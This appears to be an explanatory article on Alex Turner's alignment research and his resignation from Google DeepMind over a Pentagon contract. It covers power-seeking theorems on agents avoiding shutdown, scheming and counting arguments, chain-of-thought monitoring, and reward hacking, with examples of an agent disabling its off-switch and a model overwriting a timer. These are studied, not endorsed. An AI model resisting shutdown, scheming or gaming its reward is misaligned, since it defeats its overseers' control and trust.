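# Alex Turner's turntrout.com: Power-Seeking, Reward and Shard Theory

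## The site, its author and his break with LessWrong and Google

Turntrout.com is the personal website of Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who worked at Google DeepMind from November 2023 to June 2026. He calls it The Pond. It contains his essays and research notes since 2018, most of which he first published on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. It also contains his later judgements of them, some of them harsh. Turner became known for proving theorems about why AI systems might seek power, but he has since argued that the theorems have little bearing on the systems people actually train. Older posts on the site may express views he no longer holds.

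### The basic terms

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, including when a system is too capable for anyone to check its every step. Turner writes mostly about systems built from neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers. A network's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text.

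Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. For example, a network that moves a mouse through a maze tries many routes. A program scores each attempt, say 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the moves that led to a high score more likely. The score is the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. An optimal policy earns the most total reward possible under a given reward function.

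A mathematician can work out the optimal policy for the maze without training a network. But training may never produce that policy, and a trained network that does reach the cheese may not in any sense be trying to get reward. Much of Turner's later writing is aimed at people who failed to make these distinctions, and he counts his younger self among them.

Instrumental convergence, a term used throughout the site, is the claim that some actions, such as staying active or gaining resources, help with most goals. An animal must be alive to find food or impress a mate, so staying alive helps with nearly any goal it might have. Applied to AI, the claim is that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody built that reason in.

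### From textbooks to Google DeepMind

In early 2018 Turner became convinced that somebody had to solve the alignment problem, though he remembered little formal mathematics. He started working through the research guide of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on the problem, and posted notes on the textbooks as he finished them. They covered linear algebra, statistics and computability, and included both volumes of Terence Tao's *Analysis* and the standard introduction to reinforcement learning. He went on to do a doctorate at Oregon State University, where he designed a penalty for AI systems that cause side effects and then spent years on the power-seeking theorems.

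Turner has looked back on his doctorate more than once, with mixed feelings. In October 2024 he wrote that he was happy and proud when he thought of the 281 theorems in his thesis. But he also saw in the power-seeking papers a "brash, loud confusion" that he considered typical of LessWrong around 2018.

After Oregon he was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. In 2022 he and the researcher Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of how training gives a network (or a brain) many motives that depend on the situation instead of one fixed goal. Then he largely stopped theorising. He later said this was because AI was moving fast and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner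 remembers it, Critch advised him to do something that others could not, and to bring up the theory when they asked how he did it. The first result was the steering vector, a way of changing a network's behaviour while it runs, which he came up with in January 2023.

Since that winter Turner has also mentored in MATS, a programme in which junior researchers work for a season under established ones. He calls his group there Team Shard. Successive cohorts did much of the experimental work described on the site, and he kept the group going after he joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team. Policy was a minor part of his work in these years, though in a 2023 post he floated a ban on developing powerful models whose behaviour their makers cannot predict.

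### How the site works as a record

Turner launched the site in November 2024 with all 120 of his LessWrong posts, retouched and grouped into their original series. He said he moved because LessWrong and parts of its community fell short of his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He planned to keep cross-posting there but mostly ignore the replies. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the forum much anymore. However, his July 2026 resignation essay also appeared there, with a preface for that audience, and he answered comments on it.

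Several features of the site help readers trace what Turner believed and when. Each post shows its publication date, the date of its last update and a link to the file's edit history. Turner records a fingerprint of every change on a public blockchain so that he cannot secretly rewrite a claim and deny having made it. For posts older than the site, this record starts with the text as he imported it. When he has changed his mind about a whole body of work, he puts a warning at the top. In the notice on his instrumental convergence series, he writes that many of its posts treat reward functions as specifying goals, and adds, "This is wrong, as I have argued at length."

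A research page covers his projects in order, with a short retrospective on most of the older ones. Another page lists his mistakes; it is modelled on the one kept by the blogger Scott Alexander and was short at launch. Turner thinks arguments about AI risk rely too heavily on loose analogies, such as comparing the training of a network to the evolution of a species. He offers $50 to anyone who finds a loose analogy, with no account of a shared mechanism, in a post he has written since July 2022. If a mechanism exists but he left it out, he pays $10.

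All of this is Turner's review of his own work, and he decides what counts as a mistake. He also chose not to enable comments on the site, so readers have to go to the LessWrong copies to see the objections.

### The Pentagon contract

Turner left Google over a contract. The fullest account is his own essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which gives one side of the dispute. He does not quote private remarks without permission, describes private conversations as briefly as he can, and tells readers that they cannot verify those descriptions and should weight them accordingly. Unless another source is cited, the claims below about named people come from that essay.

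Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, asking them to end the sales. He says none of them replied. According to Turner, Google responds to such criticism by saying that the agents merely use commercially available services.

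Then the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from an existing contract and accept "all lawful use" instead. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and, as Fortune (2026) reported, ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Companies including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Turner thought "lawful" was a weak guarantee, because nobody had written surveillance law with AI analysis in mind and because the Pentagon insisted that boat strikes off Venezuela that had killed more than 150 people were legal.

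Turner tried to keep Google from signing by appealing to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini models. He thought Google would disregard the loss of a hundred engineers but might not disregard the loss of Dean. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power against any deal that crossed those lines, and about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. In March he approached Dean about an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, and Dean signed it. Turner himself had recruited eight of the eighteen signatories from Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the Google signatures added to some officials' worries about relying on the company.

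He had less success outside Google. At a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked Russell, who leads its steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to make a statement in support of Anthropic. According to Turner, Russell agreed and mentioned from the stage polling the members if time allowed. No poll or statement followed. Turner reports that the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, said it needed more time to draft a statement, that it did not know which principle to cite, and that joining the news cycle had "pros and cons". Needing more time was a fair reason with the deadline two days away, but it less easily explains why no statement came in the two months before Google signed.

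### The framework

As a counter-offer, Turner wrote a 25-page draft policy on vacation days and later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The policy consists of two standards and a body to oversee them.

Standard 1 prohibits using a company's AI in any system that selects and engages targets unless a human controls each engagement. An identifiable, accountable person must form an independent judgement about each target. A system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate does not meet the standard, even with a person nominally in the loop. Defences against incoming munitions are exempt.

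Standard 2 prohibits using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals, unless specific facts have already made the individual a subject of investigation. The prohibition also covers data bought from a broker. A judge must approve any such profiling or scoring of U.S. citizens, permanent residents, or anyone on U.S. soil.

A seven-member Review Body, appointed by the chief scientist, would check contracts against both standards but could not block them. If the chief executive overrode a finding, the override would be included in a yearly count that every employee working on AI could read, and staff could ask to leave the project. The body would have the final say only over the removal or alteration of monitoring tools.

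Turner took the draft to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their subordinates met Turner, but he never received an assessment.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms. He hoped that Google would then walk away, perhaps with OpenAI and Anthropic. The design also relies heavily on the chief scientist. Dean left Google that August, five months after the lunch, but the published draft provides for such a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair.

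### The deal and the departures

News of Google's agreement broke in late April. According to press reports Turner quotes, it allows use of Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and obliges Google to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request. It says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner reads the "should not" line as non-binding, which is hard to dispute given that Google has no veto.

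Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version for the publication Transformer, he wrote that he was unemployed and had not joined another AI company. He concluded that society cannot rely on well-meaning people to stand firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

Hassabis had come to roughly the opposite view years earlier. He had tried and failed to get DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure inside Google. Afterwards he told his biographer that a governance board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and that earning trust and a say in decisions did more good. Turner answers that a person with that influence faces the same pressure, with less transparency and with shares in the company. The contract is decent evidence for Turner's argument,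 though it cannot show what Google would have signed without Hassabis there.

Turner is right on the narrower point that Google's AI principles changed. The 2018 version listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance work. In 2025 Hassabis co-authored the announcement of new principles that dropped those prohibitions. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", explaining that the principle had always been for benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the world had become more dangerous.

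Turner's argument about Dean is weaker. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat would have left some binding provision in the contract. But a threat could have failed, since Google may have preferred losing Dean to accepting such a provision. Google's ethics reviews also sometimes had an effect. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that the company quit a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after such a review.

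Turner quotes Google's management defending API access to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms, as a responsible way to support national security. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.) A commenter on LessWrong offered a different defence, suggesting that a company in Google's position might do best to agree and then stall. Turner replied that a contract that gives Google no veto and requires it to adjust the filters leaves little room for stalling, and that he saw nobody in the chain of command who wanted to try.

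In August Dean left to start a public benefit corporation with colleagues, as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced. He said he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman the same day, and a spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Turner added a note to his essay saying that no public information tied Dean's exit to the Pentagon, but that he was glad Dean had now honoured his pledge. Other employees did resign over military work. One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer whom Biddle interviewed that October for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

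### Monitoring on a classified network

One of Turner's objections, drawn from his own field, is that models in classified data centres would be under weak oversight. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is an imperfect guide to what the model is doing, but reading it is one of the better ways to catch a model that is deceiving its users, and Turner expects any credible safety argument from Google DeepMind to rely on it. A classified data centre sends nothing back to Google, so the company can't read the reasoning, and by default the military has no staff trained to do so. A model with bad aims could do the most damage in this setting, because it would be poorly monitored and close to powerful decision-makers. Turner hopes the military will build up the expertise.

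Turner is guessing that Google delivers the model on servers on the government's premises with no outside connection. If he is right, the isolation causes the problem, and a contract with both of his red lines would have the same gap. A separate part of his framework addresses this by requiring any use that touches either standard to run where the company can still monitor and suspend the model. It allows only narrow models on isolated networks, such as those for translation or maintenance work, after researchers have removed their other abilities. The monitoring he specifies there is designed to detect forbidden uses by the customer, and he would have to extend it to catch deception by the model.

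## Side effects and power: the formal results and their limits

Turner's first research problem was how to stop an AI system from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. A designer can reward a robot for cleaning a room, but cannot list every vase and cable it should leave alone. In 2018 Turner tried whitelisting, in which an agent learns from examples which changes to objects are acceptable and is penalized for any others, such as a vase turning into shards. This method still requires someone to sort the world into objects and decide which changes count.

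Turner soon gave up the idea that impact is a change in the state of the world. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts, he argues that an event matters to people because it changes how well they can get what they want. A bomb in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but has little impact in this sense, because it doesn't ruin lives as the same bomb would in a city.

### A penalty for changing what is attainable

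Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns this idea into a formula. Besides the reward function for the task, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

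Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Dividing this penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) keeps the units of the auxiliary goals from mattering. The agent earns its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, so a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot waits. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, leaves the first at 10 and cuts the second to 4. The penalty is 6 and the divisor is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the push reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2 on a task worth 1. A slightly longer route that keeps the crate movable is now better. Turner hoped that actions that wreck the goal people have but failed to write down would usually wreck some random goals too.

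The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, because disabling its off-switch would make the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP on five tiny grid worlds. In three, the agent could jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its off-switch. The other two checked whether the penalty itself caused odd behaviour, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for the reward and then putting it back to break. AUP got the best outcome in all five, compared with two for an ordinary agent and three for relative reachability, a rival method that penalises making states of the world harder to reach. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the AUP agent that succeeded in all five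 worlds had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, while a version that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing cells of certain colours, and they measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

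| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build grey cells, many green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells spawn at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value protected the green cells better than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed on its own. In the last task, where the world kept changing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. This supports Turner's case against measuring impact by the state of the world. However, the main comparison used the same levels for training and testing, and the AUP agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

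By October 2024 Turner found the original use cases quaint. He thought a robot running on a language model might break a vase through clumsiness, but he found it hard to imagine one that knew you wanted a clean room and smashed the vase to finish sooner. He thought AUP might still help language-model agents check in before drastic actions, or that one could simply ask them to. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to such agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers.

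### POWER

The off-switch problem is a case of instrumental convergence, and in 2019 Turner set out to prove that such convergence exists. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. V*(s) is the most total reward an agent could collect from s onwards under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't control it. The factor in front turns the total over an infinite future into an average per step.

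In a simple example, a state leads in one step to any of k end states, where the agent then stays permanently. Each end state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the end state with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every later step. The discounted total is M(γ + γ² + ...) = Mγ/(1 − γ), which POWER multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to give M. POWER is therefore the average of the highest of k uniform draws, which is k/(k + 1). It is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

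An agent at a fork can take one branch to a single end state, shutdown, or another branch to three end states. If it cares only about the long run, it wants the best of the four, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the larger branch is the right choice for 3/4 of reward functions. This fraction equals the POWER of three end states because the chance that shutdown's reward, a fresh uniform draw, falls below M, the highest of the other three rewards, equals the average value of M.

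The theorem doesn't need the uniform distribution, which was an arbitrary choice. Suppose a reward function favours shutdown, giving it 10 and the other three end states 5, 2 and 0. These four numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it in the larger branch, making that branch optimal. Turner and his co-authors prove more generally that if the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, then for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

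The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the first is a detour. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds the agent can fully observe, and the claim that such agents would hoard resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

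### Beyond optimal policies

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. Its results cover any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if permuting the setting can change its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. If n different permutations do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. This recovers the 3-to-1 ratio at the fork, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only that the larger branch would be chosen at least as often as the smaller.

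Even very simple procedures can qualify as retargetable. One sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the setting is 1 and to safety if it is 2 through 6. A procedure that always picks the ghost does not qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

Training can also be retargetable, which Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can make it train an agent that leaves. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Its agent stays in the first room if the key there earns more than the sword, and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. They speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can teach many different tasks, and that advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents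 that seek power.

Alongside these papers, Turner wrote about corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. He called an AI non-obstructive if switching it on leaves people at least as able to achieve every goal in some set they might have as leaving it off. In another post he argued that one strict form of corrigibility is "VNM-incoherent", meaning that no consistent ranking of outcomes can produce it. An agent that ranks outcomes will generally prefer some corrections to others, which gives it a reason to influence the people who choose them. He also studied POWER in multiplayer games, where one player's gain can come at another's expense.

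### What follows for trained systems

Turner now regrets that the 2021 paper treats reward as the agent's goal, and in October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting it. He worried that readers would think optimal policies were useful in practice for forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. The 2022 paper already concedes in a footnote that it uses "reward function" loosely. The objection applies less to its theorem, because the setting can be anything that affects the outcome. But applying the theorem to a real training run requires showing that permuting the rewards would flip the resulting system's behaviour, and the argument about Montezuma's Revenge only sketches how that might be shown.

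Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close part of the gap. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which need not be the training reward, and consider every goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It never visited any of the states ahead during training, so training doesn't constrain their values under the agent's goal. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could return to for ever produces a goal that favours carrying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

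The proof assumes that no outcome is worse than nothing, that the agent cares a lot about the future, and that training picks at random among the goals that fit. It also assumes that the new situation shares no states with training, and the result depends heavily on this. A system that had learned anything general about obeying a request to stop would presumably carry some of it over to the new situation, but the model excludes that possibility.

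The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that any of these theorems supports the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with most of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that power would be useful to an agent therefore does not show that the agent would pursue it, let alone at humanity's expense. He also objects that the theorems do not account for the designers. The fact that a good reward function has many bad permutations matters little if nobody is going to permute it. Decent people help an old lady across the road even though most permutations of the true moral values would advise against it.

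His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, designers can easily fix agents that resist shutdown. But if a sensible agent would see Dreamland as shutdown under another name, the prediction is wrong, and counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

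Turner had addressed a version of this worry in a 2021 post, arguing that the environment and the agent's design determine the states, so a theorist cannot choose them arbitrarily. This answers the objection that the states are arbitrary, but it doesn't resolve Thorstad's dilemma, because his designers would actually build Dreamland. The dilemma is a problem for using the theorem to make forecasts, but it doesn't affect the theorem itself.

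*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more moderate conclusion. It finds some truth in the claim that power is instrumentally convergent, but concludes that the claim predicts little because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than another. The claim predicts more where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Counting arguments

All these theorems count reward functions or goals and give each permutation the same weight. Turner and his colleagues had noted in a footnote that some permutations might be more likely than others in practice. In 2024 this equal weighting became central to a wider dispute about whether AIs will scheme, meaning behave well during training so that they can gain power later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it behave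 well for the right reasons.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator on shard theory, criticised this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never work. Suppose a network has learned to sort images into ten classes and is then given a thousand new images. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. Yet trained networks label most new images correctly because training strongly favours some solutions over others, which a bare count of the possibilities doesn't take into account.

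Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count a network's possible parameter settings, or programs weighted by simplicity, and that this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. He added that it might still favour schemers, since training would only need to land on one of many simple goals. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming was Belrose and Pope's main target, had relied on a looser version of the counting argument. He wrote that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so absent further argument, one should take the possibility seriously.

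Hubinger's reply preserves the form of the argument, but the conclusion now depends on which goals training favours, and counting cannot determine that. Carlsmith's version is still a reason to investigate, though it doesn't give a particular probability.

Turner sided with Belrose and Pope. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which grew out of a draft of theirs, he wrote that counting arguments give roughly no evidence that a language model will start scheming after ordinary training on text and some tuning on human feedback. He said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Companies now train their leading models to act as such agents, so the exclusion has grown to cover much of the field.

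### Is the danger in the plans themselves?

Some people think the argument for danger needs no assumptions about what training favours. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, argued to Turner that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. Rob Bensinger had given a fuller version of this argument in 2023. He imagined picking a plan at random, with shorter plans favoured, from all those that would achieve a very hard technical goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He holds that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever or whatever wrote it.

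Turner answered in an essay that Bensinger's claim, that most *plans* for reaching one hard goal are dangerous, is different from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. He calls Bensinger's version success-conditioned convergence, and argues that both claims need an assumption about how the AI chooses. One such assumption is that it picks plans at random, favouring short ones, but an AI with an aversion to lying would choose differently.

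Reality limits an agent's options. Turner imagines himself in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind another at the other end. With only a few minutes there, he cannot have both, whatever his psychology, but the hallway does not determine which he picks. Similarly, the world determines how much likelier an AI is to succeed if it ignores safety, but whether it accepts the lower chance of success that comes with respecting safety depends on the AI. Turner concedes that if a task has no safe solution, the danger comes from the task. He also concedes that training an AI very hard for success might, by default, produce one that picks dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

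A commenter on LessWrong thought this missed the point, and compared dangerous plans to gas in two equal containers joined by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will find about half the gas on each side, because very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% on one side. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could produce an uneven split, but counting arrangements is still a good first explanation of why a person would fail to. The commenter suggested that dangerous plans might be similar. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the plans rather than the way we generate them. The commenter answered that this left open whether the analogy holds. Another reader objected to the word "psychology", since Turner's argument was about which policies are likely and not directly about an AI's internal computations.

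Turner is right about the logic, though as the commenter says, it does not settle the practical question. But counting possible arrangements works for gas because the particles' motion shuffles them through those arrangements. The analogy holds only if training samples plans in a similarly unbiased way, and neither Bensinger nor the commenter gives a reason to think it does.

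## What reward does in training, and shard theory

In 2022, Turner decided that most of his field had misunderstood how reward affects the goals an AI learns in training. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner had done a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had believed this. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, which grew out of conversations with Quintin Pope, he argues that reward changes a network, but that the network need not end up with reward as its goal.

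### How reward changes a network

His main example is a person eating pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were mostly about the friends, the nearby shop and lifting the slice, so the person becomes slightly more drawn to pizza and company. If the person had instead been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and they might eventually have come to care about reward itself.

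Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. At the pizza shop, such an agent would take the reward and leave the pizza. In a footnote, he guesses that unless they were really hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his argument, though he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

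He also imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. He renames reward the "cognition-updater" because he thinks the word "reward" misleads people by suggesting something anyone would enjoy. The button strengthens whatever made the robot pick up trash. If a robot that cares about trash later works out what the button does, it has good reason not to press it, because doing so would make it press the button more often and stop cleaning. Pope added that the robot might still seize the button to keep anyone from changing its values, but he counted that as power-seeking.

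The first version of the essay described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because an update can do more than strengthen existing computations. He now writes that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a network.

### Convergence and selection

This doesn't conflict with the theorems that guarantee, under certain conditions, that a learning algorithm will arrive at the optimal policy. Those guarantees don't cover real agents, which don't explore thoroughly enough; an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Value iteration, one algorithm with such a guarantee, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to its neighbours. If the guarantees held for people, Turner points out, a learning algorithm could force anyone into addiction. The value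 of cocaine on the far side of the world would spread back, state by state, to wherever the person was, and they would set off to get it.

Turner also disputes a more common argument, that training must favour systems that want reward because it keeps whatever earns reward. He points out that evolution kept whatever spread its genes, yet people do not devote their lives to doing so. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours approaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

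Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the forum copy. He expected a policy of doing whatever will probably earn reward to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so he expected training to select the reward-seeking policy. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thought incomplete exploration might prevent this, since a clever agent that already likes finishing tasks can avoid experiences that would change that preference. Christiano replied that this would work only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave an example of a mismatch. He said an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate highest.

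Christiano's argument is the stronger one here. In Turner's example, the red object always accompanies reward, so training can't distinguish the two. In real training, the intended task often differs from what the grader rewards, and whenever it does, the update favours whatever followed the grader. The strength of this effect depends partly on whether the network already represented the grader in some way that the update could reinforce.

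### Definitions and predictions

In a later essay, Turner separated his claims about reward. He argues that nothing in the definition of reward makes it an agent's target, and that in realistic settings a reward function doesn't represent a goal. He says both points would hold even if someone trained a reward optimizer. His claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue reward is a prediction that an experiment could refute.

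Turner directed his point about definitions at people who treated reward-seeking as part of the definition of reinforcement learning. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Turner reads Yudkowsky's 2022 post "List of Lethalities" as predicting disaster partly on this basis. Turner makes the same criticism of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Turner had overstated his case and that fewer people were making the mistake than he thought. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on networks that learn goals other than the one they were trained on, already contained the basic point, according to one of its co-authors. Turner objected that the paper still calls reward an objective. The dispute is partly about wording, but Turner's own power-seeking papers show that the confusion was real.

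### Gwern's objection

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without building a model to predict the effects of its actions. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks this limits the argument to a largely obsolete class of agents. An agent with a model can plan, so if someone tells it that the cheese has moved, it goes straight to the new place. Gwern says people and language models both work this way and both pursue reward.

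Turner answered that the note describes what he analysed, and that the lesson applies more broadly. He agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its capability comes from searching through plans and scoring them by an explicit reward. He doesn't count AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, as such a system, because it relies heavily on a trained network to evaluate positions.

Gwern also argues that the claim fails for model-free training. In one example, a machine has two levers, and only the left one gives a reward at first. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A second network has a memory and a record of its past rewards, and is trained by the same method while the reward switches back and forth. After a switch, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes over,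 with no further training. The learning rule contains no planning, but it has produced a network that tracks and seeks reward.

This refutes any claim that model-free training cannot produce such a network, though Turner had allowed in 2022 that some algorithm might. It doesn't test his definition, because the two-lever task consists only of getting reward. Gwern's point about language models is more damaging. They learn from text by people who plan and pursue rewards, so they may already do the same when reinforcement learning begins.

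### Reward hacking and the revised prediction

By 2025 people were asking Turner whether the frequent "reward hacking" of language models had proved him wrong. He answered that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, an AI scores well by an unintended route, such as hardcoding the answers to a test instead of writing the program. In reward optimization, it pursues reward for its own sake, such as by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner calls what researchers have observed "basically pure specification gaming", which his 2022 essay was not about. He admits he had drafted a post conceding a partial error before he remembered this.

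It can be hard to tell whether a model has attacked the reward itself. One model, told to minimise a function's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. A LessWrong reader thought this looked like an attack on the reward, but another replied that the timer supplies information to the reward function, as a camera would, and is not part of it.

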